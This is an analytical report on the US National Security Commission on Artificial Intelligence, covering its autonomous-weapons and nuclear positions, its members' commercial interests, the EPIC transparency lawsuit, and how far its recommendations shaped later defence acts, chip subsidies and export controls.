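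Everyday use of AI has grown much faster than these reforms. GenAI.mil, which offers Pentagon staff commercial AI tools, had 80,000 users in December 2025, about 2 per cent of the department's 3.5 million people, and 1.5 million by June 2026. These figures come from the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as reported in the news article *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Some of this use is office work, such as drafting personnel evaluations and award citations. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put more of their tools on classified networks.

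On this evidence, the Pentagon met only part of the target by 2025. Access to software, one of the commission's goals, became widespread about six months after the deadline. Commercial companies largely provided it, and some had agreed in 2025 to sell AI tools to federal agencies at deep discounts. The Pentagon was slower on the parts that only it could do.

### Human judgement and autonomous weapons

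An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates it. American weapons have had some autonomous functions for more than eighty years. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of NSCAI's final report, the commissioners supported developing such weapons further and opposed a worldwide ban.

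The commissioners argued that these weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorises their use and if the weapons are "properly designed and tested". They thought better target recognition might even save civilians, and cited a study which found that about half of the incidents in which US forces killed or injured civilians in Afghanistan came from misidentified targets. The laws of war also forbid an attack that would harm civilians out of proportion to its military value, and the commissioners wrote that a human commander must make that judgement.

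The commissioners thought that once a commander had authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, a weapon could complete the remaining steps alone. How often it should stop for new approval would depend on the setting. A system that spends a long time in a city, where conditions change quickly, might need approval more often than one under the sea or in space. The commissioners feared that requiring approval at every step would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which are less precise. Breaking Defense (2019) noted that the commission's first interim report had already defended autonomous military systems without using the phrase "human in the loop".

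The commissioners relied on a 2012 Pentagon directive to limit this flexibility. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development starts and again before the military fields it. The commissioners concluded that existing procedures could ensure that American autonomous weapons would be safe and reliable.

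That conclusion fits badly with the commission's own chapter on testing, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. There the commission wrote that AI systems are "often brittle" at the limits of what they can do, and that those limits are hard to know in advance. It said traditional testing was not good enough and that the government would need "an entirely new type" of testing. The chapter on weapons refers readers to these proposals, but officials who approve a weapon depend on test results, and in 2021 the commission thought the necessary tests did not yet exist.

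### Why the commission opposed a ban

The commissioners gave three main reasons for opposing a treaty against autonomous weapons. Countries had been discussing such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, so a treaty might be too vague or might ban weapons the United States already had. Nobody could check compliance, because autonomy lies in software, and inspectors would need access to secret code at short notice. Promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would restrain only the countries that obey international law. The commissioners added that a treaty could divide the United States from allies who signed it.

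The difficulty of checking compliance is the strongest of these reasons. A software update could make a human-controlled drone autonomous, and an inspector could not see the change from outside. The lack of a definition is a weaker reason, since countries could agree to limit particular weapons without one. The commissioners left room for such an agreement if it became possible to verify.

The commission's case against Russia and China rests on limited evidence. Neither country had published anything like the Pentagon's 2012 directive, and the commissioners wrote that the two countries' procedures were secret, "if they exist at all". Russia had used poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles in Syria. A Chinese company, Ziyan, advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. These facts are good reasons for distrust, especially of Russia. But a country that keeps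 its procedures secret may still have safeguards, and a company's sales claim is weak evidence of how China's army would use a weapon.

### The campaigners' objections

Human rights and arms control groups objected that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021), an article for the Arms Control Association, contrasts this objection with the commission's reply that properly designed and tested weapons can comply. The commissioners described a weapon that works as intended under a responsible commander, while the campaigners doubted that anyone could guarantee this in battle. The Afghan figures show that human soldiers make many mistakes, but not that a machine would make fewer. The commission's own remarks about brittle systems support the campaigners' doubts.

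The commissioners also wrote that a human can and should answer for what an autonomous weapon does. They explained in a footnote that the commander is clearly responsible when a well-tested weapon carries out his or her intent. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon does something nobody intended. The commissioners said governments have a duty to design and test weapons properly and to have rules that ensure someone is accountable in such cases, but they did not say who that should be.

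Campaigners had more success on the danger of escalation. Klare wrote that the Arms Control Association arranged a meeting between experts and representatives of the commission in November 2020. The experts feared that commanders on both sides would rely on AI in the heat of battle, that events would move faster than anyone could understand, and that this could lead to the unintended use of nuclear weapons. They asked for human control of all nuclear decisions, automatic barriers against escalation, and talks with Russia and China. The final report includes all of these in some form. The commissioners may already have been considering them, so this does not prove that the experts changed the commissioners' minds.

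### Nuclear weapons

The commissioners wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. This was already American policy, since only the president can give the order. They hoped a declaration would reduce other countries' fear of a sudden AI-launched attack and encourage them to make the same promise. Russia was a particular concern because it had reportedly built a "dead hand" system to authorise a nuclear launch automatically. Chinese representatives at unofficial talks had hesitated to say that China would make such a commitment.

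Nobody could verify this pledge either, but the commissioners thought it would still help. They compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does. But the situation they described is what game theorists call an assurance game, which is easier to solve. A country that wants automatic launch only because it fears that its rivals have it loses the motive once it trusts them. That trust is hard to build when no one can check the promise. The commissioners also admitted in a footnote that a leader might choose automatic launch for another reason, such as trusting machines more than people to carry out the order.

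The commission therefore accepted for nuclear weapons the kind of unverifiable promise that it had rejected for autonomous weapons in general. It also thought that pressuring Russia and China would be worthwhile if they refused to make the promise, although it had argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would put little pressure on either. The main difference is that the pledge would restate existing US policy, whereas a ban would require the United States to give up weapons that the commission wanted. The stakes are also much higher with nuclear weapons, which is a good reason to accept an imperfect promise.

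The pledge would cover only the decision to launch. The commissioners wanted AI to help with early warning and with checking whether a reported missile launch was real. This could prevent false alarms, but even if only the president can order a launch, that order might be based on an AI error.

### The dangers and the proposed remedies

The commissioners wanted speed but also saw it as the main danger. They expected AI to increase the pace of war and reduce "the time and space available for de-escalatory measures". AI weapons could malfunction, interact with enemy systems in ways nobody had tested, or misread a signal as an attack. The commissioners also expected governments to face pressure to field untested systems and to choose designs that react faster but leave less time for human oversight.

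The commission discussed this pressure mostly as a problem with other countries, above all Russia and China. But if the slower side loses, as it argued, the United States faces the same pressure. The commission advised Pentagon leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies", and it relied on American testing and procedures to control that risk.

The remedies, and the money and dates that NSCAI attached to them, were as follows.

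| Danger | Proposed remedy | Money requested | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authorises a nuclear launch | Public pledge by the United States, then by Russia and China | None | The next Nuclear Posture Review, for the US pledge |
| AI escalates a conflict by accident | Talks with Russia and China | None | None |
| Badly designed weapons behave unpredictably | Standards agreed with allies | None specifically for weapons | None |
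| Nobody can verify an arms control agreement | Research on ways to check AI weapons | None | None |
| AI weapons spread to terrorists and others | Research on built-in safeguards | None | None |
| AI systems fail in conditions nobody tested | New testing methods and a senior official for responsible AI in each security agency | $21.5 million a year for the officials and their staff | None in the chapter's official summary |

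The talks were the most developed proposal. The United States already had a regular security dialogue with Russia, and the commissioners wanted to add AI to it and start a similar one with China. China had resisted such a dialogue for nearly a decade but had recently shown signs of interest in discussing military AI. The talks could lead to confidence-building measures, practical steps that make each side's behaviour easier to predict. One would be an agreement on encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft at sea. Another would be "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a system from escalating in certain situations without a person's approval.

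The commission also gave some detail on its two research proposals. AI weapons might keep tamper-proof records of their actions, which foreign inspectors could examine if they suspected a violation. This would ease the problem of secret code, since the inspectors would see the records and not the software. To stop misuse, engineers might build in locks against unauthorised users. The commissioners pointed out that the United States had shared similar locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, but they were not sure that AI had an equivalent that would make a weapon safer without also making it much more powerful.

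### Whether the remedies had the same backing

The commission proposed much less money and fewer deadlines for addressing the dangers of military AI than for fielding it. It asked for $8 billion a year for military AI research and gave the Pentagon deadlines of 2021 and 2025. Its funding table has no entry for the chapter on autonomous weapons. The closest item is $3 million for the State Department's arms control and security office, but that money was for promoting the military use of AI with allies.

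Part of the gap arose because a presidential statement costs nothing and diplomacy costs little compared with weapons. Some of the $8 billion could have paid for research on testing, and the commission requested $25 million for AI test facilities at the government's standards agency. The commissioners wrote that they had put the detailed steps for reducing these risks in the chapter itself because the subject was so important. But research on verification and safeguards would need budgets, and talks with China could have had a target date as easily as a military network. Without budgets and dates, Congress had no easy way to tell whether officials were falling behind.

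The Pentagon has since cut back its oversight of weapons testing. Its independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office to cut staff, and it lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's ability to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Some of the remaining staff were covering types of weapon they did not know well, and they told GAO's auditors that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

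These findings cover all weapons, not just those with AI, and the commission had wanted to strengthen testing. But the cuts came as the Pentagon was trying to field weapons faster. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. Staff at the testing office, DOT&E, told GAO they worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid certain tests. In its *2025 Annual Report*, DOT&E said the department still needed "significant and sustained investments" in its test facilities to check weapons against threats that use AI and other new technologies.

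## Who shaped the commission's conclusions, and did their interests matter?

The commission asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars for AI, and several of its members worked for companies that could expect to receive some of it. Critics complained that executives who stood to gain from the spending had written the case for it. It is fairly easy to show that these members had a stake in the recommendations, but much harder to show that the stake changed what they recommended.

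### The companies on the commission

Four commissioners held senior posts at Oracle (Safra Catz), Amazon (Andy Jassy), Google (Andrew Moore) and Microsoft (Eric Horvitz). All four companies rent out computing power and storage, and the US government is a large customer. In 2018 Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were competing for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and Google had considered bidding. The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI, and in December 2022 it chose all four companies for a replacement worth up to $9 billion. All four stood to gain business from the commission's plans for military cloud services and shared research computing.

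Other members had smaller ties. According to biographies the commission compiled in December 2018, Katharina McFarland worked for the defence consultancy Cypress International. Gilman Louie was a partner in a venture capital firm and sat on an advisory board at Cubic, a military contractor.

The commission split into four working groups. A May 2019 status update, released with Catz and Gable's *AI Commission* emails (2019), lists their members.

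| Working group | Members |
|---|---|
| AI research | Moore (Google), Schmidt (formerly Google), Horvitz (Microsoft) |
| AI for national security | Catz (Oracle), Jassy (Amazon), Ford, McFarland, Chien |
| Workforce and education | Griffiths, Work, Mark, Clyburn |
| International competitiveness | Matheny, Darby, Louie |

Every member of the research group was a current or former employee of Google or Microsoft, and the commission's $40 billion request was for research. The group on international competitiveness, the one best suited to questions about China, had no member from the four cloud companies. Company influence is therefore easier to suspect in the funding request than in the commission's view of China.

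### Schmidt's investments and the disclosure rules

Eric Schmidt's position was more complicated because he was also a private investor. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rules. The New York Times had reported in 2020 that he was an investor in Rebellion Defense, a start-up that sells software to the military.

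Members of federal advisory bodies usually count as "special government employees", and many disclose their finances to ethics officials in confidence. EPIC, the privacy group that sued the commission, learned from the released records that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form. Knowing that he had filed it did not allow the public to compare his holdings with his advice.

The law also permits some conflicts of this kind, so Schmidt could have followed every rule and still had a financial interest in the outcome. It bars officials from working on a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances, such as a contract for a company they own shares in. Under ethics regulations, that term does not cover broad policy choices that affect a large and varied group. A proposal to spend $40 billion on AI research would probably count as a broad policy choice, even if the person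 making it owned shares in dozens of AI companies.

### EPIC v. NSCAI

Many details of the commission's early work became public only because EPIC went to court. In February 2019 EPIC asked the Pentagon for the commission's records and for access to its meetings. The Pentagon said it needed more time and declined to expedite the request. On 11 September EPIC asked the commission directly. The commission acknowledged the request but did not answer it, and EPIC sued 16 days later. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied mainly on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request agency records, and on the open-meetings law for advisory committees.

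The government's lawyers argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so did not have to release records. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument on 3 December 2019. The Freedom of Information Act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost the same words to create the commission. The defence act that created the AI commission also set up a cyber security commission and expressly exempted it from the information law, so Congress could have exempted the AI commission but did not.

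In April 2019 the commission's chief of staff, Michael Gable, told the commissioners that all email on their official accounts was "subject to the Freedom of Information Act", according to the Catz and Gable emails. Six months later the government's lawyers argued in court that the Act did not apply to the commission.

The government then argued that the commission could not be subject to both laws. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that it could, and Law & Crime quoted his description of "Janus-like transparency obligations", after the Roman god who looked both backward and forward. Besides releasing past records, the commission now had to announce its meetings in advance and publish its papers. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that the two sides settled the case in July 2021.

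By the time of the June ruling, the full commission had met five times in private. Schmidt does not seem to have insisted on meeting privately. In released emails from July 2019, he suggested holding "some more public meetings", which he believed the law did not require, and the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, agreed (Schmidt and Work, 2019). But openness was not a priority either. EPIC (2020) noted that a report on best practices for advisory commissions, which the commission received in early 2019, had no recommendations on transparency or public participation.

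The commission released records in 14 batches between January 2020 and February 2021. The first batch contained emails about a footnote in the 2019 interim report that sharply criticised Europe's data protection law, which binds Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. A company's interest might show in a passage like this, but the commission removed the senders' names from the emails.

### The "Chinese Tech Landscape Overview"

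The best-known document from the case is NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (May 2019), a set of slides. The title page has the label "NSCAI Presentation" but no author's name. Much of the content appears to come from inside Google. Several slides have links beginning with "go/", which Google staff use for internal pages. One slide includes a warning that users of an Indian payments app might "never touch Google". Another includes advice to plan for a Chinese demand that "we" hand over the technology behind TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

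It is unclear how many commissioners saw the slides. The full commission met that month, and NSCAI's *Plenary Session #2, May 20, 2019* (2020) lists briefings from the White House science office, the National Security Council and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition. It does not list the slides, though the commission may have used them at a smaller meeting.

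The author divided the life of a technology into three stages: creation, adoption and iteration (improving a product once many people use it). America led in creation, but China adopted new technology faster, for three reasons:

- China had fewer older systems to replace. Few people had credit cards, for example, so they moved straight to paying by phone. Chinese payment apps handled $12.8 trillion in 2018, against $578 billion for PayPal.
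- It had a huge consumer market in very dense cities.
- Its government actively supported new technology, for example by deploying facial recognition.

Mass use then produces data and revenue that help improve the invention, so a country that adopts it early might eventually overtake the country that created it. The author predicted that this would happen in medical diagnosis and "smart cities", and thought it possible in self-driving cars.

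The slides present surveillance as an example of this pattern, calling it "a killer application for deep learning", meaning a use so valuable that it creates a market. Chinese police forces bought facial recognition early, and their contracts covered the high initial cost of development. Companies such as SenseTime could then sell the same software cheaply for office doors and payments. The state also held data that no private company could easily collect, reportedly including the faces of more than a billion people and 40 million DNA samples.

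The author was less sure about the outcome than these examples suggest. One slide says that it is "too soon to say what will happen", because most advanced research was still in the West and many centrally planned projects had failed. Another makes the case for cooperation between the United States and China on AI, including shared norms on data privacy and autonomous weapons.

### Whether the slides recommended Chinese-style surveillance

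The writer Naomi Klein brought the slides to a wide audience in a May 2020 essay for The Intercept. She read them as evidence that Schmidt's commission saw the Chinese government's partnership with companies on mass surveillance as a competitive advantage. She feared that American technology companies wanted similar arrangements at home.

The first part of this reading is well supported. The author described surveillance as an advantage for China's AI industry and wrote that streets "carpeted with cameras" were useful for managing traffic. The author also presented American safeguards as a source of delay, describing medical AI projects as "mired" in health privacy rules and drug regulation. The author devoted much more of the slides to the commercial benefits of Chinese data collection than to the people whose data the state collects.

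The second part goes beyond the text. No slide recommends that the United States copy Chinese surveillance or weaken its privacy laws. The closest is a remark, on a slide about an online shopping festival, that American companies could gain from Chinese ideas.

EPIC's summary is also slightly misleading. It says that the document "highlights the 'draconian' consequences of China's AI use". That word comes from a slide on how China's social credit schemes, which rate or blacklist citizens, could become harsher in future. The author thought Western reporters had exaggerated how harsh those schemes already were.

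The commission's later recommendations are better evidence of what its members wanted. According to EPIC, the final report called for risk assessments of government AI, stronger powers for the federal privacy oversight board, and a task force to propose legal limits on the use of AI. EPIC had asked for immediate binding limits, which the commissioners did not recommend. This outcome suited both the companies that sell AI to the government and the agencies that buy it, so it does not show whose interests the commissioners had in mind.

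### Schmidt's private emails

Emails from July and August 2019 show that Schmidt, the commission's chairman, took the security argument seriously in private. On 2 July he asked what the country should do if China annexed Taiwan and the supply of the fastest chips "drops to zero". Staff wrote a one-page paper on the question within two weeks, and the same danger became a main reason for the commission's chip programme in 2021.

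Schmidt also circulated evidence against the commission's view. On 20 July he sent Bajraktari and Horvitz a summary of what he had heard from Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher who translated Chinese writing on AI. Schmidt called Ding "a true China expert" who had "said some things different from what we have been saying". Schmidt wrote that, in Ding's opinion, the idea that China was a peer "is not actually true", because China was far behind in both AI and semiconductors. Ding also thought that America gained more from welcoming Chinese students than it lost through theft and spying. On openness, Schmidt noted, "we agree on this".

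The commission's later reports reflect the second of these opinions much more than the first. The commissioners defended open research and skilled immigration, but in 2021 Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas". This pattern fits a commercial motive, because technology companies benefit from foreign talent and the case for federal money would have been less urgent if China were weaker. It fits an innocent explanation equally well, because Chinese AI had advanced in the two years between the email and the report, and Ding was only one expert among many.

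On 8 August Schmidt forwarded an article to several people, including Moore, who worked for Google. In it, Ding criticised the investor Peter Thiel for attacking Google's AI laboratory in Beijing without disclosing that his own company, Palantir, had large military contracts. Schmidt evidently knew that a financial interest could undermine an argument about China, at least when the argument was directed at Google, his former company.

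On 19 August Work sent Schmidt and Catz a summary of a report on the technology industry by campaigners against autonomous weapons. Schmidt replied that the pressure would probably produce "a separate new class of startups" fully committed to Work's vision. By the following year he had invested in at least one such company. In the email Schmidt made a prediction about the industry and did not mention his own money, so it shows that his roles on the commission and as an investor overlapped, but not that one drove the other.

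These emails are limited evidence of motive. Gable had already warned the commissioners that their official messages could become public, so they had reason to write carefully.

### The replies

Much of the country's AI expertise was in these companies, so a panel without anyone from Google, Microsoft or Amazon would have known less about what AI could do and what it cost. This is a good reason to consult executives, but a weaker reason to give them votes. By July 2019, staff had already met experts from universities, think tanks and companies more than 80 times, and executives could have given advice in the same way.

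The voting rules are somewhat reassuring. A substantive decision needed eight of the 15 votes, so the five members with past or present senior posts at large technology companies could not pass one alone. Republicans and Democrats had each chosen six commissioners, and the commission approved the final report on 1 March 2021. Agreement between the parties makes a partisan motive unlikely, but it does less to rule out commercial interest, because both parties had appointed technology executives.

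Staff also did much of the drafting. In May 2019 they sent Catz a draft press release that quoted her as saying "there is a race on, someone is running it, and we are still stretching". She replied, "That's fine." The emails do not show whether the phrase was originally hers. In August, staff wrote a statement of beliefs and then asked the commissioners for comments. Bajraktari called the statement a strong foundation for the first interim report.

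The best reply is that Work and other officials had linked AI to rivalry with China before the commission existed, so they did not need to get the idea of competing with China from a technology company. This reply does not cover the size of the research budget or the demand for cloud services, from which the companies had more to gain.

Not all of the companies' interests favoured confrontation. Google and Microsoft had research laboratories in China, so the commission's refusal to recommend a full break with the country served their interests too. To explain both the commission's urgency and its restraint by commercial interests alone, one would have to treat nearly every recommendation as self-interested.

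A recommendation that changed after a company objected would be clearer proof, as would one that a commissioner defended in private on commercial grounds. The commission withheld many of the passages where such evidence might appear. In NSCAI's summary of the May 2019 meeting, the five bullet points after "The Chair or Vice Chair stated that the Commission should" are blank.

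## How much of US AI policy came from the commission?

The commission could only advise, so its influence depended on whether Congress and the White House followed its advice. Much of later US policy resembles what it recommended, including subsidies for chip factories, export controls on China and a White House plan for winning an AI race. This resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because officials may have taken the same ideas from other people or reached them for their own reasons. The evidence that policy came from the commission is strong for a set of modest clauses in two defence acts, and much weaker for the big decisions about chips and China.

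### A commission that drafted laws

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made its advice easy to adopt. Its first recommendations, in March 2020, came with a funding table and draft legislative language that members of Congress could paste into a bill. In July the commission proposed 35 more actions in a memo (NSCAI, 2020), where the commissioners admitted that they were still trying "to separate hype from reality".

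The commission also had allies on the House subcommittee that handles military technology. Elise Stefanik, who had introduced the bill to create the commission, was the subcommittee's senior Republican by 2021, and Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, chaired it. Both attended the joint hearing on 12 March 2021 where Schmidt, Work and colleagues presented the final report (*Joint Written Testimony*, 2021), 11 days after the commission had approved it. The commission planned to spend the next six months working with Congress, the White House and the Pentagon, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. Its executive director wanted specific proposals in the next defence act.

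Langevin and Stefanik obliged by offering 11 amendments to the 2022 defence bill, which the committee adopted by voice vote. In his announcement, archived by Vote Smart, Langevin said that the amendments implement the commission's recommendations. A sponsor's own attribution is about the best evidence of the commission's influence, short of a match between its wording and that of the amendments.

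### The defence acts for 2021 and 2022

Former commission spokesperson Tara Rigler told The Batch, a newsletter for AI developers, that nineteen of the commission's recommendations went into the 2021 act (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*). They included a test of recruits' computational thinking and training to help government personnel offices recruit AI specialists. Ideas this specific probably came from the commission.

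Rigler's list also included funding for civilian AI research, but the commission has a weaker claim to credit there because it was supporting an effort already under way. The 2021 act contains the National AI Initiative Act, which created a White House office to coordinate federal research on AI. Senators had introduced a similar bill in May 2019, and House members introduced this one in March 2020, the same month as the commission's first recommendations.

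Shared research computing has a similar history. In March 2020, the commission called for a national AI research infrastructure in the name of "democratizing" access (Leach 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). Stanford researchers were campaigning for a "national research cloud" at the same time. In the 2021 act, Congress set up a task force to plan one, and the government opened a pilot in January 2024.

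Rigler gave the commission too much credit when she described the State Department's new cyberspace bureau as a response to the commission's concerns. The department had told Congress of its plan for such a bureau in June 2019, five months before the commission's first interim report.

The commission's influence is easier to trace in the 2022 act. The *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes several sections that closely match what the commission had asked for.

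| Section of the 2022 act | What Congress required | What the commission had wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | Goals and performance measures for using AI across the Pentagon | Performance goals for AI readiness by the end of 2021 |
| 227 | Simpler contracts between the Pentagon's shared AI platform and leading AI companies | Wider use of faster ways of purchasing |
| 228 | Courses on new technology for generals, admirals and senior civilians, compulsory within five years | Basic digital literacy throughout the Pentagon |
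| 1118 | Federal job categories for software and data specialists | A way to recruit and keep technical staff |
| 1531 | A plan for modern computing infrastructure on which to build and test AI | A shared digital system for the armed forces |

Others had complained about the Pentagon's software and hiring before the commission did, so some of these provisions might have passed without it, but Section 247 could not have, because it deals with the commission's own recommendations. It required the defence secretary to respond to every recommendation in the final report that concerned the Pentagon, with either a plan for carrying it out or a reason for refusing. The Pentagon also had to brief Congress at least once a year on its progress and on the funding for each activity, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*, an entry in a database of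 AI laws.

Very little of this had to do with China. Section 1251 did fund comparisons of American and Chinese military technology in fields such as hypersonic missiles and quantum science, but even a country without a rival would want job categories for data scientists. The commission's clearest successes were in management reform, which legislators could vote for without accepting the premise of competition with China.

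### How many recommendations did the government adopt?

Shortly before it closed, the commission counted "over 19" of its recommendations in the 2021 act, with others under consideration for the 2022 act and for bills outside defence, according to ExecutiveGov (2021), a news site about federal officials. The commission had a reason to count generously, and its figure does not separate clauses that Congress copied from those it rewrote.

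The Batch's report that the commission's recommendations had gone into "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone is certainly wrong. The 2022 defence act, which President Biden signed on 27 December 2021, was only the 81st public law Congress had passed that year.

Some people also claim that Congress or the executive had carried out about 20 per cent of the recommendations by December 2024. They cite the Stanford summary, which describes the provisions of a single act and contains no percentage, and the House AI task force's report of December 2024. The figure is not very reliable, because it comes without a list of the recommendations counted or a definition of "carried out". It may be roughly right, since the commission made scores of proposals in five reports, often repeating or revising earlier ones, and the total depends on how one counts the repeats.

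The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body that reported on cyber security in March 2020, offers a better model for such a count. Its successor project publishes a score every year and explains its categories. FDD, the think tank behind the project, counts a recommendation as implemented if it appears in an enacted law or an executive order, or if officials have taken some other definitive action (FDD, 2025). "Nearing implementation" covers partial adoption and bills with a clear path to approval, and "on track" covers proposals still under consideration. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) used these categories and found that the government had fully implemented about 35 per cent of the 82 original recommendations. Another 34 per cent were nearing implementation and 17 per cent were on track.

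A year earlier, the share fully implemented had been 48 per cent. FDD attributed the loss of momentum partly to budget cuts and a lack of stable leadership at key agencies. Adoption can therefore go backwards, and a single total for the AI commission would not show this. A total would also count a new job category the same as $32 billion a year for research.

### Chip factories

The commission wanted about $35 billion for computer chips. In August 2022 Congress provided $52.7 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act, including $39 billion to help companies build and equip factories. The act is the largest policy anyone might credit to the commission, but it had many other supporters.

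The commission called for American leadership in AI hardware in March 2020. Three months later, members of both parties introduced the CHIPS for America Act, which included the later law's main ideas of grants for factories, money for research and a tax credit. Congress approved the grant programme in the 2021 defence act but did not fund it. Biden pledged to support chip funding, according to VentureBeat, before the commission published its final report, which made its own proposal for a chip tax credit. A worldwide chip shortage was also closing American car plants that year, which gave many legislators a reason to act that had nothing to do with AI.

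The CHIPS Act would very likely have passed without the commission. It had its own sponsors, the chip industry was lobbying for it, and carmakers needed chips. The commission's early support may still have helped, particularly with members of Congress who cared about defence.

The science half of the act is further from what the commission wanted. The commissioners had proposed a separate agency, the National Technology Foundation, but Congress created a technology directorate inside the existing National Science Foundation. That design comes from a bill that Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young introduced in May 2020, ten months before the final report.

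### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also restricted the work Americans could do for advanced Chinese chip plants. Earlier measures had mostly targeted particular companies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rules as a decisive shift because they directly targeted the computing power behind advanced AI.

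The commission had asked for narrower controls than the Biden administration imposed. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, mainly by coordinating controls on chipmaking machines with allies. It repeated the two-generation goal in its press release, which Datanami carried as *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The administration acted alone at first, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their own restrictions in 2023.

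The administration had also given up the commission's goal in favor of a harder policy. Three weeks before the new rules, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying only a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He was speaking at a conference held by SCSP, the commission's successor, which shows that the administration and the commission's former leaders were close.

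The details more likely came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its researchers had published detailed studies of China's dependence on foreign chips and equipment, and several joined the Biden administration. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was also one of the 15 commissioners, so if he influenced the controls, it is hard to know whether to credit the commission, CSET or Matheny himself.

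### The 2024 memorandum and the nuclear promise

The National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, resembles the commission's work but shows little sign of having come from it. Its aims were to advance American leadership in AI, use AI for national security, and make the technology safe and trustworthy. The commission shared these aims, but they are broad enough that almost any government might have chosen them. Biden had ordered the memorandum in an executive order on AI a year earlier. The memorandum also required the government's new AI Safety Institute to test the most capable AI models for dangers such as help with cyber attacks. The commissioners had written nothing comparable in 2021, when ChatGPT did not yet exist and they thought general AI was decades away.

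The promise about nuclear weapons matches the commission's proposal more closely. The commission had proposed that the next Nuclear Posture Review include a pledge of human control. In that review, published in October 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decision. But the promise was easy to make, because it restated existing policy, and Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar statement that summer.

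### What Congress and the White House turned down

The commission's least successful proposals were the ones that needed a new institution, a lot of money or a change to immigration law.

- **The digital academy.** The commissioners wanted an accredited university that would train technologists for the civil service, much as West Point trains army officers. Defense One (2021) reported that they had already noticed interest in Congress, but Congress never founded the academy. The government did start a two-year fellowship for young technologists, the U.S. Digital Corps, in August 2021. It is far smaller than a university and grants no degrees.
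- **The competitiveness council.** No president set up the White House technology council that NSCAI had first called for in October 2020. The council would have been cheap, so money was not the obstacle. It would have taken power from existing White House offices, which is a likelier explanation.
- **Green cards for people with AI doctorates.** The House of Representatives came close in February 2022, when it passed a bill that would have exempted people with science and technology doctorates from the yearly limits on green cards. Negotiators dropped the exemption from the final CHIPS and Science Act.
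- **Research money.** Federal spending on civilian AI research fell far short of the commission's targets.

The premise that the United States must win an AI competition with China did not by itself determine US policy. Congress refused to provide more green cards for AI researchers, even though the commissioners argued that China could overtake the United States partly because of talent, and the change would have cost the government little. Many legislators agreed that the country must win the contest but cared more about limiting immigration.

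### Commissioners in government

Several commissioners later advised or worked for the government. Matheny had the most influential post, working on technology and national security at the White House from March 2021 until mid-2022, when he left to run the research organisation RAND. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft joined the president's council of science advisers in 2021, and Gilman Louie joined the president's intelligence advisory board in 2022. Andrew Moore, formerly of Google, became an adviser on AI to the military command for the Middle East in 2023.

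These appointments gave the commission's ideas a way into government after it closed. But all four people were prominent experts before 2018, and any of them might have received such a post anyway. Only Matheny had a post that let him regularly shape policy on China and chips. Many of the commission's staff, including its executive director, went to SCSP instead, where they could keep lobbying for its recommendations from outside government.

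### The premise in the Senate's AI hearings

Laws are only one measure of the commission's influence. It could have changed how Washington thought about AI even without getting its academy. Two academic papers give a rough idea of how common the competition premise had become by 2023 to 2025.

Leach studied six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings were about regulation, journalism and election fakes, so any talk of China came up in debates on other subjects. Leach classified the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Three themes stood out: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism".

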